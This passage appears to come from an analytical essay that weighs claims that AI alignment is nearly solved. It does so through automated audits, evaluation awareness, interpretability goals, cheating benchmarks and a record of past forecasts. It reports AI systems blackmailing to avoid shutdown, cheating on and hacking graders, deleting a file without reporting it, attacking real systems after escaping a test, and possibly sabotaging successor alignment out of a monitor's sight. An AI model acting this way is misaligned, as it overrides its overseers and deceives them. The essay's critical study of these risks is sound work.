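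No leading laboratory appears to have announced that it has solved alignment. Laboratories' strongest claims concern the danger from their current models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating one step to "low", though it thought the evidence might still support "very low".

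### How an automated audit works

Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which language models test other language models. It has three steps:

1. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate. For instance, the model under test may be working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or may be about to be shut down unless it harms someone.
2. The auditing agent acts out the scenario and tries to get the model to misbehave.
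3. A separate model, the judge, reads the record and scores the behaviour.

The method lets researchers try far more situations than they could act out themselves, but it can penalise only misbehaviour that the auditor tests for and the judge detects. Leike called the method very imperfect but also the best measure of alignment available.

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests for code it had written, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most leading models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about these problems, which he later admitted "didn't age well". The memo is a useful example of an insider being too pessimistic, since most failed predictions about machine ethics were too optimistic, but it is private, so outsiders can't check how wrong it was.

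Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored as much more aligned in the audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike added that other tests and users' impressions were consistent with the audit results.

He thought the most important lesson was that the fixes had been simple. To stop models from misbehaving in ways such as blackmail, Anthropic wrote examples of good behaviour for them to imitate, added practice scenarios to their reinforcement learning, and created training data for the reward model that scores their answers. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, such misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in tests.

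That is a real success, and few pessimists would have predicted that it would take so little. But the researchers had already found this fault and could measure it. A model can have a blackmail rate of zero and still have a fault for which nobody has written a scenario. Leike also noted that if small amounts of data can easily make a model better, they can also make it malicious.

Garriga-Alonso drew on experiments from outside Anthropic. In one, a model acting as a stock trader received a tip about a merger while its managers pressed it for profits, and it illegally traded on the tip. The model almost never did this when the researchers added instructions that strongly discouraged it, and did it almost every time when the instructions strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the model had been trying to work out what its managers wanted. This is plausible and reassuring for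 the managers, but a model that does what its managers want could help a dishonest manager harm other people.

In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained simple detectors, called probes, to recognise signs of lying inside a network, then rewarded a model for answers that the detectors passed. The share of lies fell from 25 percent to 5 percent. The detectors kept working throughout, even though such training could have taught the model to fool them instead of becoming honest. Garriga-Alonso was surprised that it was so easy.

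### Learning from failures

For most of the 2010s, many researchers thought people might have to align a powerful AI on the first attempt. Developers have instead released a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and corrected faults as they appeared. Garriga-Alonso compared this to building bridges, where engineers learn from a collapse and build the next bridge better. He also expects each aligned model to help supervise its successor, a process he compared to a proof by induction.

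How well this works depends on whether people notice the failures. Suppose there will be 20 more generations of models, and each has a 99 percent chance of being aligned if the one before it was. If developers catch no failures, the chance that all 20 are aligned is about 82 percent. If they catch and repair nine out of ten failures before the next generation, the chance that no failure goes unrepaired rises to 98 percent.

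Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, agrees that current models are quite well aligned but expects the problem to become substantially harder. He thinks developers might miss the failure that matters most, in which a company uses a misaligned model to help design its successor and the model aligns the successor to its own aims instead of the company's. A model that could not take over the world itself could still do this and leave the takeover to later models. Sabotaging the research might only require reversing the sign of some experimental results, which a model could do without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read.

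Hubinger also argued that the faults found so far are the easy kind. When xAI's Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler", nobody needed a sophisticated test to see that something was wrong. The hard case is supervising a system whose work people can't evaluate, and nobody has yet had to do that across all of a system's tasks. Leike agrees that this is the hard problem. Greenblatt told Transformer that the basic methods of using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

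Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree mainly about how far the record to date can be extrapolated. Hubinger argued that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so each model will be further ahead of the one supervising it. Another researcher replied that whether the gap grows depends on the unit of measurement. If successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the gap between neighbours grows from one hour to four, but it is always one doubling. Nobody has shown which unit measures the difficulty of supervision. Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the step-by-step plan would work, but also wrote that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems. The plan's central step, in which each generation of models checks that the next is aligned, has therefore had little testing.

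Garriga-Alonso's best reply is that models write out much of their reasoning, and nobody has seen a plan to take over the world in it. He thinks the models are not yet clever enough to hide such plans, so he asks why they would suddenly start having them. This is good evidence about models whose written reasoning reflects what drives their behaviour.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It can spoil a test because the model may behave differently when it detects one.

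A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8 percent. If its successor is no better behaved but recognises 95 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5 percent. The company would appear to have nearly halved the problem, but the new model would only be better at recognising tests.

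Leike thought this explanation accounted for little of the improvement shown by the falling scores of 2025. His team used methods that examine a model's internal workings to estimate how much awareness affected the results. They also found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. After they removed the data, the finished model was less aware and better behaved, the opposite of what they would expect if awareness had been hiding bad behaviour. He said he could not speak for other companies' models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than the company believed.

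Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse, if a model decides that nothing it does in a test is real. This seems to have contributed to Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during a July 2026 test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the task's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

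The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked despite saying, when asked, that this would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

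These findings weaken Garriga-Alonso's argument based on models' written reasoning. A monitor searching for hostile plans would instead have found the mistaken claim that no real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that readily concludes its victims are imaginary could do as much damage as one that intends harm.

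Newer models did better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. The first explanation would support the optimists' case and the second would weaken it, but the scores alone cannot show which is correct.

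Nine runs out of 43 is about 21 percent, but this was a hacking task with the safeguards off, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of its own records for comparable cases. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems, and Anthropic already knew about all four. In each, the testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it some. Four in 481 million is not a useful rate either, because in most of those transcripts the model probably never had the opportunity to break into an outside system.

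A separate incident that July alarmed Amodei more. A group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the entire internet, even if it was no worse aligned.

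### Work that nobody can easily grade

Alignment research includes many judgements that have no answer key, such as which of two ideas is more promising, which Leike calls "fuzzy" tasks. Much of Anthropic's work on scalable oversight in 2025 targeted these tasks, and he reported that the team had not made much progress. His best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers, so methods that improve reasoning could not help much.

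Leike doesn't think this has to delay the automated researcher. Researchers can already score several kinds of alignment work, for example by how much of a performance gap a student model recovers under a weak teacher, or how a model does in an automated audit. For other kinds, they could write a scoring guide and keep revising it until it is hard for models to cheat. Models could also make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments several times.

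A reader of the essay objected that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Human scientists catch each other's errors partly because different groups make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of flaws, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they are copies with identical blind spots. Repeating an experiment guards against luck, but it doesn't help if every copy misreads the result in the same way. The reader added that a project requires fuzzy judgement throughout, even in choosing which results to plot, so people can't check it in one place.

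This is a stronger objection than the complaint that models lack taste. Developers can train taste to some extent, but they can't get independent opinions by running more copies of the same model. They could use rival companies' models as reviewers, which would help as long as those models hadn't learned the same errors from the same human writing.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

Interpretability research, which looks inside a model, could let people rely less on how it behaves in tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

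A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found they could separate these responses into patterns called features, each corresponding to something a person can recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. They found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be 3 percent of them.

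Researchers can also trace how features combine into steps of reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to produce Austin. In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

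Amodei separated the 2027 goal from his forecast. He said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. He worried that powerful AI might arrive first, possibly in 2026 or 2027, so the goal reflects when he thought people would need the tools more than when he expected them to be ready.

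The forum post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes the idea that interpretability can make powerful AI highly reliable. Its author once held that view. The author also corrected an early version of the post, which had wrongly attributed to Amodei the claim that interpretability was the only dependable way to detect deception.

The goal is still open. "By 2027" could mean by the start of the year, less than four weeks away, or by the end. "Reliably" and "most" also need numbers. Outsiders could test the goal fairly by planting 100 different faults in copies of a model, mixing those copies with sound ones, and asking Anthropic's researchers to find the faulty ones using only interpretability tools.

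The sound copies matter because false alarms can make a good detector useless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and the tools catch 90 percent of faulty models but also flag 10 percent of sound ones. They will flag 45 faulty models and 95 sound ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. Even a good result would have limits, since planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own in training.

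### METR's review of the low-risk claim

In its report, Anthropic defends its August 2026 rating of "low" partly by arguing that its models almost certainly don't have a severe, pervasive fault that the company has failed to notice. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic argues that each reason alone makes such a fault only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that all four together make it "very unlikely".

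Whether they add up in this way depends on how independent they are. If each of the four cuts the odds of a hidden fault in half for a separate reason, together they divide the odds by 16. But one mistake about evaluation awareness would undermine all four if they all rest on the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere.

METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the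 public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or blacked out parts, but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing, that the models can't do much harm, doesn't show that alignment is nearly solved. The risk will rise as models improve, unless alignment improves too. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), suggests that this reason may already be weakening. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning about AI that automates AI research.

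### How often agents cheat

Cheating on assigned tasks is a more ordinary fault, and researchers can count it. Garriga-Alonso wrote that models cheated far less than he would have expected from their training, that each release seemed to reduce the problem, and that a model would admit to cheating if asked. The last claim has not held up. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that all five leading models the AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most would not admit it.

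In December, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and recorded how often each one cheated. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios used 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

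The rates below for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
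| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The top of the table supports Leike, since it shows that a developer can build a very capable agent that seldom cheats. The spread of results fits poorly with the idea that alignment happens by default. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so good behaviour evidently doesn't come automatically with the ability to build a capable model. Developers have to work for it, as Garriga-Alonso would accept, and some have had much less success than others.

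Even the best rate, 0.8 percent, would matter at scale, because an agent would cheat eight times in every thousand tasks like these, though Gray Swan's scenarios may be more tempting than everyday work. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A high cheating rate may therefore be a sign of more serious misbehavior. Still, a low rate is little evidence of how a model would act when the stakes were higher and nobody could check its work.

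### What would count for or against each claim

Only Amodei attached dates to his statements. The checks below are suggestions, because none of these authors specified one.

| Claim | Date | A possible check | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike: alignment looks solvable | None | Independent experts, including sceptics, accept a method for systems whose work people can't evaluate | Still open |
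| Leike: an automated alignment researcher is in sight | None | A model and human teams work on the same unpublished alignment problems, and reviewers judge the results without knowing whose they are | Still open |
| Garriga-Alonso: present tools will probably be enough | None | Developers find a serious fault in a more capable model and fail to fix it with methods known in 2025, which would count against the claim | Still open |
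| Dalrymple: a 5–8% chance of extinction from AI | None | No direct check | Cannot be scored |
| Amodei: interpretability can reliably detect most model problems | 2027 | Researchers find most of a set of faults planted by outsiders, with few false alarms | Still open |
| Amodei: a dependable "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | The same test on the most advanced models of the time | Still open |
| Amodei: a misaligned group of agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Evaluators measure whether agents have the necessary skills in a sealed network | Still open |
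| Amodei: people can build AI safely | None | One clear success would confirm it, but no number of failures would refute it | Still open |

Amodei's worry about the internet concerns what agents could do, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. He also presented it as a danger companies could reduce by slowing down, and people who give such warnings hope to be wrong.

Garriga-Alonso took the largest risk of being wrong, because his claim covers future models and one persistent fault could count against it. A fair test would require him and a critic to agree in advance on what makes a fault serious and how long developers have to fix it. Otherwise either could explain away unfavorable results, he by calling failures lessons and the critic by calling successes easy cases.

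Dalrymple's new estimate is the most precise of these claims and the hardest to test. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to check the estimate. Survival has a probability of about 55 percent on his old estimate and 93.5 percent on the new one, so it would favour the new one by only 1.7 to 1. People could test his judgement sooner if he also gave probabilities for smaller events, such as whether an AI system will cause a stated amount of damage against its developer's intentions before the end of 2028.

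## What the cases share and how much they should count today

The table lists the 18 main claims since 2000 and how each stood in December 2026. It leaves out side claims, general theories about how a machine that understands people would behave, and Leike's conditional milestone for mid-2026.

| Claimant | Year | Claim | Kind of claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | It will build a friendly AI | Deadline goal | About 2010 | Not met |
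| Yudkowsky | 2001 | The Singularity will arrive | Dated forecast | 2020 | Not met |
| Arkin | 2006 | His team will put an ethical code in a robot's controller | Deadline goal | 2009 | Partly met |
| Arkin | 2007 | Robots can behave more ethically in war than soldiers | In-principle claim | None | Still open |
| The Andersons | 2010 | Their robot is the first to rely on an ethical principle | Existence claim | None needed | Met |
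| The Andersons | 2010 | The same approach will extend to a fuller eldercare robot | In-principle claim | None | Partly met |
| Winfield | 2014 | His robot is "minimally ethical" | Existence claim | None needed | Met |
| US Navy | 2014 | Researchers will study moral competence in robots | Deadline goal | 2019 | Met |
| Arkin | 2017 | Ethical autonomy will be usable in battle | Dated forecast | 2027–2037 | Still open |
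| Osnabrück press release | 2017 | Cars may soon make moral decisions as people do | Undated forecast | "Soon" | Cannot be scored |
| IBM | 2018 | There will be new ways to counter bias | Dated forecast | 2023 | Met |
| IBM | 2018 | Only unbiased AI will survive | Dated forecast | 2023 | Not met |
| Allen Institute for AI | 2021 | Delphi predicts people's everyday moral judgements | Existence claim | None needed | Met |
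| OpenAI | 2023 | It will solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | Deadline goal | July 2027 | Still open |
| Leike | 2023 | Researchers will have methods they trust to align an automated researcher | Deadline goal | Mid-2025 | Not met |
| Amodei | 2025 | Interpretability will reliably detect most model problems | Deadline goal | 2027 | Still open |
| Garriga-Alonso | 2025 | Present tools will probably be enough for alignment | Undated forecast | None | Still open |
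| Leike | 2026 | Alignment looks increasingly solvable | In-principle claim | None | Still open |

Five claims came true, two came partly true and four failed. Six are still open.

### Modest claims and broad descriptions

All five claims that came true were modest. Two were about laboratory robots with a handful of options, and the others were about a program that predicts everyday verdicts, a set of software tools and a programme of study. The failed claims were much broader, such as those about an AI that would stay friendly while rewriting itself or the disappearance of biased systems. Scoring claims as worded explains part of this pattern, because it favours careful wording.

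The descriptions that reached the public were often broader than the work, and many came from the claimants or their institutions rather than from journalists. IBM wrote the slogan about unbiased AI, the Allen Institute initially billed Delphi as a "moral machine", and Susan Anderson's university announced that the couple had programmed a robot to behave ethically. Scarce funding may be one reason. The AI researcher Patrick Winston said in 1982 that when money was scarce, researchers became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", as quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

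In each demonstration, people had also already supplied the machine with a correct description of the situation, which the robots' scores don't reflect. A doctor provided the Andersons' robot with information about how dangerous a missed dose would be, a tracking system gave Winfield's robot everyone's position, and Arkin's simulated drone had identified its targets before the ethical governor started work. Getting this information was the difficult part. The 1982 magazine article that quoted Winston criticized the "first-step fallacy", in which researchers take a simple working program as a sign that a useful thinking machine is on its way. The Andersons' hopes for EthEl are a mild example of this fallacy. Their approach did extend to more duties and actions, but not to a robot that a care home would use.

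Only three of the 18 claims are dated forecasts about machine ethics, over a quarter of a century, and two of those come from the same IBM list. Seven other claims have dates, but six are goals, and the seventh, Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, is about when AI would become powerful, not when it would become ethical.

### Builders judging their own work

Most of the claimants were describing projects they worked on or paid for. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late, a tendency called the planning fallacy. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites a 1994 paper by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross for the observation that managers are often good at estimating the length of projects they aren't directly involved in.

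The fallacy plausibly explains the Singularity Institute's dates, since Yudkowsky had been asking how soon he needed to finish. It explains less about Leike's missed milestone, since he and his colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious deadline. It does not explain the existence claims, where people disagree about what to call a machine that already works.

### Cases that break the pattern

The Navy promised only research, and its researchers did it. Arkin kept qualifying his claims for more than a decade and named a result that would make him concede. OpenAI chose a very broad goal but defined success more clearly than almost anyone else on the list. Garriga-Alonso made the strong version of his claim in his own essay, so his optimism was not a product of publicity.

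Researchers have sometimes been too pessimistic as well. Yudkowsky and Bensinger did not expect machines to understand ordinary language so long before superintelligence, and Leike wrote a worried memo in 2025 about faults that his colleagues soon fixed with fairly simple training. The table omits these cases because it lists only predictions that machine ethics would succeed, so it can't show whether people in this field are more often too optimistic or too pessimistic.

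### What people got wrong about AI's abilities

Forecasts of AI's abilities go back further, and several people have studied them. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions made since 1950 and collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

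The predictors often disagreed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. This is weak evidence for an old suspicion that experts choose a date close enough to make their work seem important and distant enough that nobody will check it during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another suspicion, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

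Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a badly constructed and misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding about their meaning followed. He added that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. The correction removes a popular reason for ignoring experts' AI forecasts, though it doesn't show that experts forecast AI well. It also doesn't change the figure of 34 in 95, which doesn't depend on who counted as an expert.

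Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the finding in a second paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, but their main contribution was a close look at five famous cases. They judged that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI took shape as a field, would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its time but proved wildly inaccurate. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an outsider, was much closer to the truth about the AI of the 1960s. Volunteers rated the predictions in a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil surprisingly good, but found his own grading of them very inaccurate. So it would be unwise to let today's laboratories grade their own claims about alignment.

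Muehlhauser warned against making the early forecasters look sillier than they were. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article was unreliable, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as those involving face-to-face dealings with others.

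Among 67 less famous British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972, only 27 percent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser added that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in the later collection came from three groups, one of them a close circle of 1990s futurists that included Yudkowsky. He thought such a sample did not support strong conclusions.

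More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language models improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

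The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that the score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

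"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasters expected 60 percent on a test of simple computer tasks, and models reached 72.6. Their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. All of these forecasts except the hacking one are respectable.

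### Whether those errors tell us anything about alignment

Someone who has underestimated AI's abilities may also have been too pessimistic about alignment. The same companies work on both, in the same models, and a more capable model could do more of the alignment research. Leike's memo and the surprise at MIRI over language are slight evidence for this view.

However, the forecasts Todd checked had clear results: a test score, a sum of money or a proof. Developers can train directly towards results like these and see at once whether they have succeeded. Their fast progress on alignment has been on the problems where they can do the same, such as how often a model resorts to blackmail in tests. Nobody has such a measure of how a model will behave once people can no longer judge its work.

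Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", which is progress from hard work and money, and insight, which needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind but bad at predicting insight. They recommended accepting a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster has made a good case that grind is all the problem needs. Garriga-Alonso's claim relies on grind, since he expects developers to succeed by continuing to do "all the obvious things". He has a reasonable case that this will work for the faults developers have found so far, but he is mostly extrapolating to systems that nobody can check.

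Faster progress in ability also leaves less time for alignment research. Suppose a forecaster expects that in six years AI will be too capable for people to supervise, and that reliable methods for supervising it will arrive in four, leaving two years to spare. If abilities advance twice as fast as expected and alignment research doesn't speed up, the AI arrives after three years and the methods come a year too late. If the better AI also makes alignment research one and a half times as fast, the methods arrive after two years and eight months, with four months to spare. So if ability forecasts were too slow, that could be good or bad news for alignment, depending on how much of the acceleration reaches alignment research.

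### Why nobody can compute calibration

Measuring calibration requires stated probabilities, and almost nobody on the list gave one. The few that exist are of little use. Yudkowsky's 90 percent for a Singularity between 2005 and 2020 can be checked, but it was a forecast about AI capability rather than machine ethics. Leike's 85 percent for "some version" of his plan has no deadline, and Dalrymple's estimate of extinction risk can't be checked against what happens.

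If a scorer turned words into numbers, perhaps reading Garriga-Alonso's "fairly convinced" as 80 percent, the result would depend on the scorer's guesses about what people meant. There are also far too few cases. It takes roughly 60 forecasts with known results to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often someone's 80 percent forecasts come true. People who forecast AI's abilities are at least beginning to build such records. Todd, for example, reported that three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and that two were much too slow.

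### Laplace's rule and the choice of cases

Without probabilities, only the hit rate remains, and a hit rate from a handful of cases can mislead. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a correction in the eighteenth century. Before looking at the record, treat every possible success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The estimated chance that the next case will succeed is then

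(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

If a coin has landed heads three times out of three, the estimated chance of heads on the next toss is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent, whereas the raw hit rate is 100 percent.

Ten claims have a result, not counting Yudkowsky's forecast about ability. The estimate depends heavily on which of them we put in the reference class, the set of past cases we compare a new one to. The table below counts "partly met" as a failure, except in the second row.

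| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Estimate for the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims with a result | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| The same, with "partly met" as a success | 10 | 7 | 67% |
| Modest claims about one task, tool or programme | 7 | 5 | 67% |
| Claims with a deadline | 6 | 2 | 38% |
| Broad claims, well beyond one task | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Deadlines for aligning advanced AI | 2 | 0 | 25% |
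| Announcements by a leading laboratory that it has solved alignment | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last two rows show a weakness of the rule. As the class becomes more relevant, it also becomes smaller, so the estimate moves back towards 50 percent, a figure that reflects the starting assumption more than the evidence. Armstrong and colleagues noticed the related problem that forecasters who extrapolate from a group of similar cases rarely justify the grouping beyond saying that the cases seem alike.

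A claim that alignment is nearly solved belongs with the broad claims, because it is about how AI will behave across many tasks, including new ones. The 20 percent estimate for that class is a reasonable starting point but very uncertain. Even after three failures in three cases, Laplace's assumptions imply a 1 in 16 chance that the true success rate is above 50 percent. The three cases also differ greatly, and whoever sorts claims into "modest" and "broad" already knows which ones failed.

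The rule is also useful only for estimating whether the next claim of a certain kind will come true. A run of failed announcements would be poor evidence that alignment is impossible, just as a run of failed diets is poor evidence that nobody can lose weight.

### How much an announcement should change anyone's mind

Suppose a company announces that it has solved alignment and defines what it means by "solved." By Bayes' rule, how much the announcement should affect a listener's belief depends on how much more likely companies are to make such announcements when they are true than when they are false.

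Imagine 1,000 situations, using invented starting numbers. In 100 of them a company has a solution, and it announces the solution in 90 of those. In the other 900 it has no solution, but optimism or pressure leads it to make the same announcement in a third of them. Someone then tests the system. A real solution passes nine times in ten, and the table compares a weak test with a strong one.

| What the listener knows | Situations with a solution | Situations without one | Chance of a real solution |
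|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The company has announced a solution | 90 | 300 | 23% |
| It also passed a test that one false solution in 5 would pass | 81 | 60 | 57% |
| It passed a test that only one false solution in 50 would pass | 81 | 6 | 93% |

The announcement raises the chance modestly, from 10 to 23 percent. If companies made false announcements in only nine of the 900 situations, the same announcement would raise it to 91 percent. Past claims should affect a listener today mainly by changing their estimate of how often such announcements are false. Each broad claim that fails suggests that people make such claims too easily, so the next one deserves less weight.

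Showing that a machine does well in situations its builders chose adds very little evidence, because the Andersons, Winfield and Arkin could all show this in their earlier projects. A narrow system is about as likely to pass such a test as one with dependable values, so the result hardly helps to distinguish them.

A test that the earlier systems would have failed is much more informative. Delphi failed within days when strangers chose the questions. Arkin's governor would have failed immediately if given raw camera images with nobody to label the civilians. The Singularity Institute's design would have failed any test that required a running system.

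Three old failures aren't enough to prove that a test is strict, however. Even if a test would have caught all three, Laplace's rule gives it a 1 in 5 chance of passing the next false solution, the same as the weaker test in the table. To justify the figure of 1 in 50, a test would need to catch 48 false solutions out of 48. There haven't been that many, so researchers would have to make them, for instance by deliberately training models with hidden faults. Even then, the figure would apply to natural faults only if they were about as hard to find as planted ones.

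Automated audits fall between these extremes. They caught real faults in the models of early 2025, so the better scores since then are evidence of improvement. But nobody knows how often a model passes because it has recognised that it is being tested. Until someone finds out, optimists and pessimists can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same audit.

### The objection that the cases are hand-picked

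A critic could say that anyone can make a field look foolish by collecting its mistakes. People had this argument in 2022 about Yudkowsky's record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on AI risk. His examples included Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast and a 1999 guess that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and, by default, lead to human extinction.

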